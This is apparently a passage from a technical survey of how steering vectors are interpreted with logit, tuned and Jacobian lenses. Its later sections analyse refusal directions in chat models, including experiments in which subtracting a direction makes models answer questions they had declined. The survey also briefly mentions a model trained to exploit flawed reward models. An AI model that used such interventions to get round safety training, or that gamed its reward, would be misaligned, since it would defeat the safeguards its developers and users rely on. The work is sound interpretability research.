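Wu and colleagues ran a version of this test on their vectors that switch a model from one software tool to another. They split each vector into a part along the output row for the first token of the new tool's name and a remainder. The part along the row had only 7% to 17% of the vector's length, but at the last layer the remainder worked much less well than the whole vector. In Qwen3 4B, the whole vector switched the tool in 93% of 30 tool pairs, and the remainder switched it in none.

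At its original length, the small part also switched none of the pairs on its own, so it can't account for the whole vector's success by itself. It switched all of them when Wu and colleagues scaled it up to the length of the whole vector. The whole vector probably succeeds by making the new tool's name more likely and the old one's less likely at the same time, and neither part alone does enough to change the model's choice. Each pair either switches or doesn't, so the two parts' separate success rates needn't add up to the whole vector's.

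Vectors from earlier layers can steer a model with little direct effect on the relevant words. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studies backtracking, in which a model stops and reconsiders an earlier step in its reasoning. A vector computed at layer 10 of a base model caused backtracking in the version trained for reasoning, although the vector's projection onto the vocabulary didn't favour words associated with backtracking. Vectors from later layers did favour those words but steered less well. Simply boosting the words therefore doesn't explain the layer-10 vector's effect.

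### Vectors that detect a concept but suppress it

Some steering vectors detect a concept very well but push the model away from it. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, looked for such vectors in the outputs of individual attention heads. For each head, they subtracted the mean output on examples without a concept from the mean output on examples with it. They kept a vector if an example with the concept scored higher on it than an example without the concept at least 85% of the time, or 80% for truthfulness.

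For some heads, adding one of these vectors to the head's output reliably weakened the concept, though it would normally be expected to strengthen it. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one vector for wealth-seeking ranked pairs of examples correctly 97% of the time, but the more of it Torop and colleagues added, the less the model favoured wealth-seeking answers.

They collected three inverted vectors for each combination of three models and five concepts, 45 in all, and measured their effects again on separate data. Inverted vectors therefore aren't limited to one model, but the sample doesn't show how common they are, because they searched for such vectors and picked the strongest. Braun's vectors moved the wrong way on some questions, whereas here the average effect is reversed, even though the vector detects the concept well.

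The reversal is visible inside the model before it generates any text. Adding an ordinary vector makes later heads respond as if the concept were present, while adding an inverted one makes them respond as if it were absent. Torop and colleagues used this difference to tell 45 inverted vectors from 45 ordinary ones, and classified 81% of them correctly. They then used it to decide which vectors to flip in an existing method that steers many heads at once. Flipping them improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments on written answers, and all three exceptions were in Qwen.

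This kind of reversal doesn't show up in a word list. If later layers respond to an added vector d by writing −2d, the total effect is −d, so a vector with "careful" at the top of its list makes "careful" less likely. Torop and colleagues studied single heads, and vectors added to the residual stream may reverse more or less often. Comparing the model's output when the vector is added and when it is subtracted shows which direction the effect takes.

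## Do lenses that account for later layers give better word lists?

Multiplying d by J, the Jacobian of the later layers, before projecting it would make such a reversal visible in the word list. But J differs from prompt to prompt, so the best-known lenses replace it with one fixed matrix per layer. The tuned lens uses a matrix trained on the model's predictions, and the Jacobian lens uses the average of J over many texts.

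### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. It adds a matrix A and a constant vector b to the logit lens, with separate values for each layer:

logits = W_U · norm(A h + b)

The model itself stays fixed. Training adjusts A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final probabilities and the lens's, which is zero when the two agree:

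KL = Σ p_final(t) · log(p_final(t) / p_lens(t))

*QLENS* (2025), which builds on the tuned lens, describes the lens's matrix A as a change of coordinates from the middle layer's space to the last layer's. The constant b can correct for tokens that the logit lens scores too highly. A is a full matrix, so it can undo a rotation, unlike the restricted version that Nadaf tried on function vectors.

For a steering vector, b drops out:

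(A h₁ + b) − (A h₂ + b) = A (h₁ − h₂)

The tuned-lens word list for a direction d is therefore W_U · A d, which leaves out b. This matters because b sometimes accounts for nearly all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compared several lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In the first third of the layers, A was close to the identity matrix, and without b the tuned lens made almost the same predictions as the logit lens. At those layers, the tuned lens should give a steering vector nearly the same word list as the ordinary projection.

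At later layers, A may add information of its own, because training rewards it for using anything in the activation that helps predict the output, whether or not the model uses it. Suppose two coordinates of the activation are always equal in the training text, and the model uses only the first, to raise the logit of "Paris". The lens predicts equally well however A divides the weight between them. If A splits it evenly, a steering vector along the second coordinate gets "Paris" at the top of its word list, even though adding the vector has no effect on the model's output.

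On a prompt whose answer was "red", Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model, and "Mars" ranked lower, if it appeared at all. This suggests that the tuned lens can show the final answer early, in place of intermediate steps. They found it less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting those steps. Billa had a related concern and chose the model's own unembedding because a fixed matrix, unlike a trained probe, can't learn the answer by itself.

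### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues build the Jacobian lens in four steps.

1. Run the model on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like its training data.
2. For each prompt, use backpropagation to find how a small change in the activation at one position would change the final residual stream at that position and at every later one.
3. Average the resulting matrices over positions and then over prompts. This gives one matrix per layer, written J̄ here.
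4. Put J̄ in front of the usual output step.

In symbols, with t the position of the change and t′ the position of its effect,

J̄ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t) over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

logits = W_U · norm(J̄ h)

Setting J̄ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Each row of W_U J̄ is a vector for one token at one layer, and the word list for a steering vector d ranks the tokens by their entries in W_U J̄ d. For Sonnet 4.5, the default lens leaves out the last layer because including it sometimes made the lists noisier.

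The averaging separates what a direction means in general from its effect in one prompt. Suppose adding a "France" direction changes three logits as follows.

| Context | France | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for a capital | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Prompt asks for a language | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Prompt asks for a country | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated prompt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

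A Jacobian from the first prompt alone would put "Paris" at the top. The average puts "France" there.

Averaging also loses information. The list is the same for every prompt, so it can't show how a function vector produces "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan. A direction that raises "yes" in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half would score zero for "yes".

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out when the averaged Jacobian is also the best linear fit. If activations follow a normal distribution, it equals the least-squares slope

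Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

where y is the final state. Fitting and differentiating would then give the same lens. Real activations are not normal, and massive activations are an extreme case. In Qwen3-8B, the gap between the two matrices was larger at layers further from the output, and so was the error that comes from using a straight line for a curved function. Yan and colleagues offer this as the reason the lens fails in early layers.

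Their result also treats the final state as a function of one activation, but in a transformer it depends on other positions too. A fitted map includes any contribution from those positions that correlates with h. The Jacobian holds the other positions fixed, which is a reason to prefer it for predicting the effect of an added vector.

They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobian's size. They scored how often intermediate concepts appear in the top ten, averaged over six tasks. Keeping only the largest 20% of pairs raised this score from 18.7 to 22.1, while keeping only the largest 1% lowered it to 16.5. Keeping 20% didn't help on multi-step factual questions. They describe the work as still in progress.

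### Swapping and removing concepts

The lens has a vector for each token at each layer, so it can be used to change activations as well as read them. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" was high on the lens's list just before the answer. They then measured how much of the activation lay along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby".

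In another experiment, which bears directly on steering vectors, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" for many concepts. From each activation, they subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They approximated the resulting concept vector as a positively weighted sum of 16 of the lens's token vectors and set the remainder aside. The 16 token vectors typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance. The table shows how often swapping along each kind of vector brought the new word into the model's top five answers.

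| Vector used for the swap | New word in the top five |
|---|---|
| Token vectors from the lens | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector made of token vectors | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The small part that words can describe produced nearly all of the effect here, but the test favoured it in two ways. Gurnee and colleagues scaled both parts to the same length, which stretched the small part almost four times as much as the remainder. The task was also to say the word, so it didn't test whether the remaining 93% affects other behaviour.

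The comparison used six sets of prompts on which the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for multi-step facts and word associations, and large for the other four sets, which included translation, arithmetic and poetry. On the multi-step facts, removing the Jacobian lens's vector for the hidden concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's vector. In a model that other researchers had secretly trained to produce responses that flawed reward models score highly, the Jacobian lens listed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated prompts, while the logit lens listed neither.

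These comparisons all use activations, so they are only indirect evidence about steering vectors. Gurnee and colleagues state two limits that apply to both activations and steering vectors. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to put them together. The lists are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing for the lens to read or the lens fails to read what is there. Nadaf's most striking function vectors worked best within that range, at layers 2 to 8 of 32.

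### Two outside tests

Anthropic asked for a public review of the work and shared a draft in advance. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, posted on LessWrong, reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens built from only 25 prompts, though the individual results are more mixed.

| Test on Qwen 3.6 27B | Result |
|---|---|
| Translation prompts | Reading and swapping both worked |
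| Typos | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well |
| Swapping the item the model reports | Weak positive effect |
| Multi-step facts | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the hidden concept |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

The review attributes the failures to possible experimenter error or a less capable model. For the multi-step facts, it says the questions may have been too easy, because pairs such as France and Paris may be related so simply that changing one also changes the other.

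The review also notes that, in Anthropic's own appendix, a version of the lens that uses only the same position beats the logit lens only slightly. Most of the measured gain therefore comes from including words the model might say later, and less from correcting for changes in coordinates between layers. The review adds that the same-position version reportedly still reads earlier layers better than the logit lens, which the scores may not capture because the hidden concept is often still present in late layers.

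A small test on GPT-2, also posted online, compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 hardly changed the result.

The Jacobian lens's loss on this measure is expected, because the lens isn't designed to predict the next token. Gurnee and colleagues also found that it was the worst of the three lenses at this, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Its worse performance at predicting the tokens one to five positions ahead is harder to dismiss, because its average includes later positions. But these are small models from 2019 on which the logit lens works unusually well, and even 150 sequences is far fewer than Anthropic's 1,000. The number of sequences probably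 matters less than the choice of models, because ten prompts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other lenses in Anthropic's tests.

The GPT-2 test is more useful as a warning that a lens can score better without giving better word lists. When only the largest 1% of the entries in J̄ were kept, the Jacobian lens beat the other lens on next-token ranks at 7 of 11 layers. But its top token across the 60 prompts was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas. The remaining entries traced back to two of GPT-2's known rogue dimensions. A lens that always ranks common tokens highest does well on next-token ranks because the next token is often a common one. Both lenses already favor common tokens, since the constant that the output step adds to each token's logit had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency.

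### Do the listed words become more likely?

*Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) checked word lists for directions against how the model behaves when each direction is added. The directions come from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a feature, has a key vector that detects it and a value vector that it contributes to the sum. Adding a value vector to the residual stream is the same operation as steering.

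Query Lens scores tokens for a value vector v by computing W_U · J v. It computes the Jacobian J on a reference input, whereas the Jacobian lens uses an average.

To test the lists, they steered with each feature on 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in rank. The table gives the percentage of those tokens that appeared in each method's top 25.

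| Model | Ordinary projection | Tuned lens | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1 | 5.4 | 10.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 8.1 | 9.4 |

Including the later layers improved the word lists in every model, although the confidence intervals for Query Lens and the ordinary projection overlap in the last two models. The gain was largest for features far from the output, where all the lists were worst.

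The absolute scores are low. Even Query Lens found only two to four of the 25 tokens that rose most, though picking them out of a vocabulary of 50,000 or more is hard. The Jacobian also describes a tiny change on one input, while the test averages over 100 openings and several steering strengths, and a large rise in rank isn't the same as a large rise in logit. Still, this is about as direct a check on word lists as anyone has made, and most of the listed words were not among the tokens that rose most.

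The lists became more coherent but only slightly more accurate. A language model rated how well each list kept to a single theme, from 0 to 10. In Qwen3-1.7B, the average rose from 5.1 for the ordinary projection to 7.0 for Query Lens, while the share of matching tokens rose by only about one percentage point. For one GPT-2 feature, the list changed from "_resil", "SCP" and "_biologist" to "_forestry", "_deforestation" and "_zoo". A reader would trust the second list much more, but these figures justify only a little more trust in it as a prediction of the exact words.

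Lee and colleagues attribute the tuned lens's poor results to its training on whole activations, which are sums of many features and look quite unlike a single feature. Their formula for the lens also includes a bias term, b, which should cancel for a direction. The tuned lens and the ordinary projection score so similarly that b can't have dominated the word lists, but leaving it out would make the test fairer.

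For key vectors, Query Lens works backwards through the earlier layers and projects the result onto W_E. It subtracts the current token's embedding from every other token's and scales each difference to length one, so that neither a shared offset nor long rows can determine the ranking. The resulting lists contained 14% to 39% of the tokens that most strongly activated the features, compared with 1% to 8% for lists made by projecting the key vector directly. But a key vector is a reading direction, so this half of the method suits a probe better than a difference in means.

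### Naming the concept behind a steering vector

A reader may not need the exact words if the list identifies the concept. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on this easier task, using layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B.

Their own method, activation inversion, trains a copy of the model to write text for a given direction. The copy earns a reward when the original model, reading that text, has an activation with a high cosine similarity to the direction. They compared it with three other methods:

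- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in sentences and learns by having a second model rebuild the activation from the description
- the Jacobian lens, with its top ten tokens turned into a short prose summary
- corpus search, which picks the passages that best match the direction out of 10 million tokens of web text.

The test used difference-in-means vectors for 334 concepts, each made from 48 texts with the concept and 48 without. For another 119 behaviours it used trained vectors, which an optimiser had adjusted until the model preferred statements showing the behaviour. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received each method's output and picked the concept from ten candidates, so guessing would score 10%.

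| What the judge saw | Difference-in-means vectors | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation inversion | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Jacobian lens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Corpus search | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Text from the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Labelled examples of the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |

The two methods that write sentences performed about equally, and both did significantly better than the Jacobian lens. A single text from activation inversion already scored 93.7% on the difference-in-means vectors, so the gap isn't due to the judge seeing eight inverted texts and only one summary from the lens. Ten tokens carry less information than a sentence, and many of the behaviours have no one-word name.

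An 85% score is still good for a method that needs only a matrix multiplication once someone has computed J̄. It's unclear how much of the score comes from J̄, because De Schamphelaere and colleagues didn't include the ordinary projection, W_U · d. That projection might have scored nearly as well, especially at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

The right answer in this test is the concept the researchers used to build the vector, which may differ from what the vector does. For the difference-in-means vectors, the judge did better with inverted text than with text the steered model wrote. So some vectors clearly contain a concept that steering doesn't clearly express. Activation inversion can miss this difference because it looks for inputs that produce the direction and never checks the direction's effect on outputs.

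The Jacobian lens did 14 percentage points worse on trained vectors, even though the judge easily recognised the behaviours these vectors produced in the steered model's text. This may seem surprising, because the lens measures effects and an optimiser selected these vectors for their effect. But it fits the less readable word lists that Wang and colleagues got from directly trained vectors.

The same study also tried to read unstated concepts from activations. At layer 42 alone, the Jacobian lens had the hidden concept in its top ten on 21% of multi-step factual prompts. Pooling the lists from eight layers raised this to 41%. The natural-language autoencoder reached 82% and activation inversion 50%. Gurnee and colleagues count a success at any layer, so their figures are a poor guide to results at the single layer where a steering vector is added.

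When a method describes a direction in sentences, the model that writes the sentences may add content from its own knowledge. The tuned lens has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Anyone can check the output of activation inversion by running the original model on the text and measuring the cosine similarity between its activation and the direction, but a shared offset or a rogue dimension can inflate that similarity. De Schamphelaere and colleagues correct for the offset by subtracting the average activation when they report how well the inversion works.

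### Which distortions remain

A lens changes the vector before it reaches W_U, but not W_U itself. For a steering vector, this affects the main distortions as follows.

| Source of distortion | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens and Query Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers alter, reverse or erase the vector | Partly corrected, with correlations mixed in | Corrected for small changes |
| Traces of prompt words in a tied model | Corrected if A learns to ignore them | Corrected if later layers erase them |
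| Long token rows, the shared mean row, under-trained tokens | Inherited | Inherited |
| Rogue dimensions and massive activations | Depends on training | Depends on how later layers handle them |
| Concepts with no single token | Inherited | Inherited |

The table omits anisotropy in the activations because the subtraction that produces a steering vector normally cancels the shared offset. The offset does matter for single activations. The tuned lens can absorb it into its bias b, while the Jacobian lens passes it through J̄ into every word list.

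The problem in the table's third row may already have affected published results. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude's intermediate concepts often appear in English even when the text is in another language. According to the review of their work, English tokens might have longer rows in W_U, which would push them into the top ten more often. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) breaks the rows of W_U into features that many tokens share, and uses those features to explain a lens's score for a token. This makes it easier to see when two tokens score highly for the same reason.

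Whether J̄ removes a massive activation depends on how the model cancels it. Suppose a coordinate holds 2,500 and a late layer brings it back to zero. If that layer always adds −2,500, a small change to the coordinate survives to the end, and the Jacobian preserves it. If the layer instead adds the negative of the coordinate's current value, it cancels the small change too, and the coordinate no longer influences the word list. If a steering vector has a stray value of 25 in that coordinate because one set of prompts was longer, its word list would stay distorted in the first case but not in the second.

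Unusual positions can also distort the average. The Qwen replication left out the first four tokens of each text because their activations were very large. In the GPT-2 test, leaving out the first 32 positions improved the average rank of the right token in early layers from 8,320 to 408. The massive activation at the first token can't fully explain this improvement, because leaving out the first 16 positions, which also excludes the first token, improved the rank only to 1,937.

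J̄ can even add a distortion. In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the rows of W_U J̄ occupy only a small part of the space. As a result, many tokens have similar vectors, and very different directions can produce much the same words. Comparing a steering vector's list with lists from random vectors passed through the same J̄ would reveal this.

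## What do the words read from a refusal direction tell us?

No single token represents refusal, but many of a chat model's refusals start with the same word. The words read from a refusal direction can reflect this common opening without showing why the model refused.

### How the choice of direction affects its words

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models and showed that intervening on it changes whether the model refuses. Their method gives one candidate vector for each layer and each template token after the instruction, so they needed a quick way to choose among them. They looked only at the first token of the answer. For each model family they listed the tokens that usually open a refusal: "I" for Llama, Gemma and Yi, and "I" or "As" for Qwen. They then computed

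P_refusal = sum of the probabilities of those tokens

score = log(P_refusal / (1 − P_refusal))

The score is above zero when the listed words are together more likely than all other tokens combined. To pass, a candidate direction must raise the average score on harmless requests above zero when added. The choice among the candidates that pass depends on how strongly each affects the score on harmful requests.

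This rule favours directions that work through a particular word. Suppose one candidate raises the probability of "I" from 1% to 73%, which raises the score from −4.6 to 1.0. With a second candidate, the model refuses nine times in ten but usually starts with "Unfortunately", so "I" reaches only 5% and the score is −2.9. The rule keeps the first candidate and rejects the second.

If a vector's direct effect is to raise the logit of "I", that token will be near the top of its word list. Arditi and colleagues wanted to avoid such vectors, because intervening on one might only block a word. They therefore excluded the last fifth of the layers, where they expected directions to lie too close to W_U's rows for "I" and "As". They restricted only the depth and didn't measure how close any candidate was to those rows, so a vector from an earlier layer could still lie partly along them. In 11 of the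 13 models, the chosen layer was between 31% and 65% of the way through the model.

The scoring rule favors vectors that affect refusal words, but the depth limit excludes the layers where that effect would be most direct. A vector selected this way probably raises "I" mainly through later layers. Ordinary projection would miss this effect, though a lens that includes later layers might show it. Even then, a list headed by "I" would be hard to interpret, because "I" also begins compliant replies such as "I can do that!"

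Arditi and colleagues also checked that their intervention hadn't merely stopped a model from producing stock phrases. Llama 3 8B could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked to. This is weak evidence, since quoting a sentence in the prompt makes its words so likely that a moderate fall in the logit of "I" wouldn't change the output.

A better check is to choose the direction without using a list of refusal words, as *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) does. It chooses the candidate that makes activations on harmless requests most similar to those on harmful ones, and vice versa. It keeps the depth limit and rejects candidates that change the output probabilities on harmless requests too much, so it still depends partly on outputs.

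In the seven models where both methods returned a direction, the chosen layers differed by at most one, and in two models the methods picked the same vector. Scoring by refusal words therefore doesn't seem to have distorted the original choice of layer much. The methods agreed less closely when Siu and colleagues applied the vector in a different way. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scoring by refusal words selected layer 41, while scoring by activations selected layer 32.

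### A direction that reads as "as"

A direction from the last layer, which the depth limit would exclude, gives a much more readable list of words. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked for such a direction in Qwen3-1.7B, using cases where the model declined because it couldn't answer a question rather than because the request was harmful. Kazei didn't test whether the two kinds of refusal share a direction.

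The model answered 235 of 784 factual questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined the other 147, which were all about events after its training cutoff. Kazei trained a linear probe to tell the declined questions from the wrongly answered ones, using the last layer's activation just before the first token of the answer. The probe was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the best classifier that used only features of the question. The activation therefore contains some information about the coming refusal that those features don't.

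The top ten tokens for the probe direction are all forms of "as", including Chinese ones, and "there" comes eleventh. Nearly all the model's refusals open with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and "There" is the next most common opening. The opposite end of the list has rare tokens with no common theme, as one would expect, since a wrong answer can start with any name.

Projection is most exact here because no later layer can change the vector. Although the model uses the same embedding matrix for input and output, the word "as" can't be a repeat of the last input token, because every prompt ends with the same template token.

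The difference in means between the same two groups gives another list, which also starts with "as" but continues with words such as "current", "currently" and "present". This direction is 63° from the probe's, and the two share only one of their top ten tokens. Kazei concludes that the difference in means also reflects the topic of the questions and their concern with recent events. About 96% of the length of the difference in means lies in the two directions along which the activations vary most, compared with 47% for the probe. The probe approximates a difference in means corrected for covariance.

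Words like "current" might come partly from the refusal the model is about to write, which is about what it currently knows, and not only from the topic of the questions. When Kazei compared only questions about events after the cutoff, these words became even more prominent, although all the questions were about recent events.

The formula used to produce the lists may also have affected them. Kazei recorded the last layer's activations after the final normalisation had applied its gains, and the projection applies them again. This is correct for the probe, because Kazei's steering added it before the normalisation. But if Kazei used the same formula for the difference in means, the gains were applied twice in that list, which could have changed its order.

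### What the opening word controls

Kazei then added the probe direction once, after the last layer and at the last prompt token, for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. When the added vector was about 0.9 times as long as the activation, 97% of the answers opened with a refusal word, but only 30% were full refusals. For example, the model had first said that Luis Llosa directed *Emilia Pérez*. With the vector added, its answer began with "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez, which is also wrong.

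The table shows how often the same 30 questions led to a full refusal after different changes.

| Change | Full refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Probe direction added | 30% |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature for "as" added | 30% |
| Vector trained to produce refusal openers added | 30% |
| First word forced to be "As", no vector | 37% |
| First word forced to be "No", no vector | 27% |
| Random vectors added | at most 13% |

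With 30 questions, a measured rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 49%. But the match between steering and forcing the word doesn't depend on the measured rates. A vector added after the last layer at one position can change only the next token. Once the model has produced "As", the rest of the answer is the same as if someone had forced that word, because the model always picks its most likely token. The small differences between steering and forcing come from answers that opened with another refusal word. The experiment therefore can't show whether a similar vector added earlier would control more than the opening.

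The rate for "No" is also a reason for caution, because forcing it produced almost as many refusals as forcing "As" did, even though "No" isn't among the refusal words Kazei counted. Forcing a neutral word such as "The" would show how much of the effect is specific to refusal openers, but Kazei doesn't report that test.

Kazei got a more informative result by subtracting the vector, scaled to 0.3 times the length of the activation, on 30 questions that the model had declined. The share of answers opening with a refusal word fell from 100% to 23%, and full refusals fell from 100% to 40%. Most of the remaining responses were wrong answers. Control vectors of the same length left at least 29 of the 30 refusals in place. The model still had access to everything the earlier layers had computed about the question, but changing the first word was often enough to make it answer. In this model, the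 opening word helps cause the refusal.

However, a model can open with a refusal and still answer the question. When Kazei steered the model strongly enough that it opened with a refusal on all 30 questions it had answered correctly without steering, it still gave the right answer to 53% of them.

The three vectors in the table are 50° to 81° apart, yet all of them produce the opener. The next table gives the percentage of 201 wrongly answered questions for which the first word of the answer became a refusal word, for vectors of different lengths relative to the activation.

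| Vector | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction | 22 | 35 | 45 | 92 |
| Feature for "as" | 40 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained vector | 54 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Here, different vectors share an effect because they share a component that contributes to it. The probe direction has a cosine of 0.25 with the "as" feature, so a probe vector of length 1,500 contains about 375 units of the feature. On its own, 400 units of the feature changed the first word to a refusal word for 11 of 30 questions, while the full probe vector produced a refusal word for nearly all of the 30 questions it was tested on. The rest of the probe vector must therefore help too, partly by making other opening words, such as "there", more likely.

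The probe also separates the two groups of questions better than the "as" feature does, though it needs to be longer to change the first word. Kazei's trained vector changes the first word most easily. Its word list consists of forms of "as", which is expected because Kazei trained the vector to make those words more likely.

Even at the last layer, the words at the top of a list may never appear in the output. Another feature, active on 97% of the refusals, has a word list of apologies such as "Sorry" and "Oops". Kazei added it at strengths at which the "as" feature worked every time. None of the 60 answers opened with an apology, and at the higher strength 13 of 30 opened with "There". The apologies probably scored too far below other words to begin with for the added feature to raise them to the top.

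Kazei's probe directions for two other models also gave openers: "Regret", "Formal" and "Alas" in Gemma 2 2B, and "I", "Given" and "As" in Llama 3.2 3B. The Gemma direction comes from layer 19 of 26, so later layers can respond to it. At about 0.9 times the activation's length, it produced full refusals on 40% of wrongly answered questions. Random vectors produced them on 3% to 20% across the strengths tested. The Gemma direction's rate reached 87% only when the vector was about six times as long as the activation. The Llama test was inconclusive because it had only 12 wrongly answered questions and used vectors that were too long.

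### Different reasons for refusing

Safety refusals are more varied than "As of my knowledge cutoff", and a single direction may not cover them. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026), *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) found several independent directions that can each control refusal.

Joad and colleagues computed 11 difference-in-means vectors, each from a different kind of request. Some requests were for hate speech or help with a crime, while others lacked necessary information or treated the model as if it were a person. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of vectors had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Vectors from different samples of the same kind of request had average cosines of at least 0.95, so chance differences between prompts don't explain the lower cosines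 between kinds.

Two vectors can have a cosine of about 0.5 without sharing a refusal component, because Joad and colleagues used the same pool of harmless prompts for ten of the 11 vectors. Suppose the average activations for hate speech, incomplete requests and harmless requests are all equally far from each other. They form an equilateral triangle, so the vectors from the harmless average to the other two meet at 60°, and their cosine is exactly 0.5.

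Steering gives better evidence that the vectors share something. At the strengths Joad and colleagues chose for Gemma, every vector made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. They conclude that the vectors act as one control for how often the model refuses. But differences between the vectors would be hard to see with rates so close to 100%. The vector for incomplete requests was also an exception in Qwen-7B, where the model refused 50% of the prompts it should refuse, with or without steering.

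The vectors differed more in how they made the model refuse. For each vector, a language model sorted the steered answers to 25 prompts by the reason given. The table shows the results for four of the vectors in Gemma.

| Requests used to build the vector | Most common reason given | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as a person | It lacks the ability | 100% |
| Lack necessary information | The request is unclear | 76% |
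| Ask for hate speech | The request is harmful or unethical | 72% |
| Ask for professional advice | The request is harmful or unethical | 100% |

When someone asked how to steal money from an old lady, the vector for incomplete requests made Gemma reply that it didn't understand. The vector for professional advice made it add that it wasn't a lawyer. The match between a vector's category and the refusal it produced was less clear in Llama 3 8B and Qwen-7B, where the vector for requests that treat the model as a person mostly produced refusals about harm.

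A word list from one of these vectors that contained "lawyer" or "unclear" could accurately describe the manner of the refusal and still miss the part that makes the model refuse. Joad and colleagues also examined the vectors with sparse autoencoders and found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to a style or subject. Words that appear on several vectors' lists are therefore better candidates for describing the shared core, provided the harmless prompts also differ from vector to vector.

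### Harmfulness and refusal

A vector made by subtracting a model's activations on harmless requests from its activations on harmful ones reflects both whether the request is harmful and whether the model is about to refuse. The subtraction can't separate the two because chat models refuse most of the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones.

The model seems to represent harm and refusal separately. Joad and colleagues cite Yeo and colleagues (2025), who found different sparse-autoencoder features for harm and for refusal, and Zhang and Sun (2026), who split refusal into one direction that detects harm and another that carries out the refusal. They also cite evidence from Zhao and colleagues (2025) that information about harmfulness may already be present at earlier layers and at the last token of the user's request. The refusal direction comes from the template tokens after the request,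 where it could contain information about both harm and refusal.

Arditi and colleagues found that their refusal direction also separates harmful from harmless requests in base models, which haven't had chat or safety training. If base models don't refuse, as they assume, the direction must represent something closer to harmfulness in those models. But Joad and colleagues point to evidence that base models already refuse a substantial share of requests, so the finding doesn't settle whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal there.

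An experiment by Siu and colleagues separates harmfulness from refusal more directly, although they designed it for another purpose. They told models to refuse everything, so harmful and harmless requests got the same answer. The difference in means between these two sets of prompts should still contain harmfulness, but much less about whether the model refuses. They then removed the instruction and added this vector on harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of these requests that the models refused.

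| Model | Vector from ordinary prompts | Vector from prompts that were all refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63 | 1 |

In the smaller Llama and in Gemma, a vector that should mostly represent harmfulness was almost enough to cause refusal. In the largest Qwen it had no effect, although the method picked the same layer and token position for both vectors. Harmfulness isn't perfectly separated from refusal, because the model has two reasons to refuse a harmful request, the harm and the instruction, but only the instruction for a harmless one. Still, the results suggest that the share of a refusal vector's effect that comes from harmfulness varies a lot between models.

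Words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" in the word list would describe the request or the reason for declining it, and they could be read from a vector that cannot make the model decline.

### One direction, many languages

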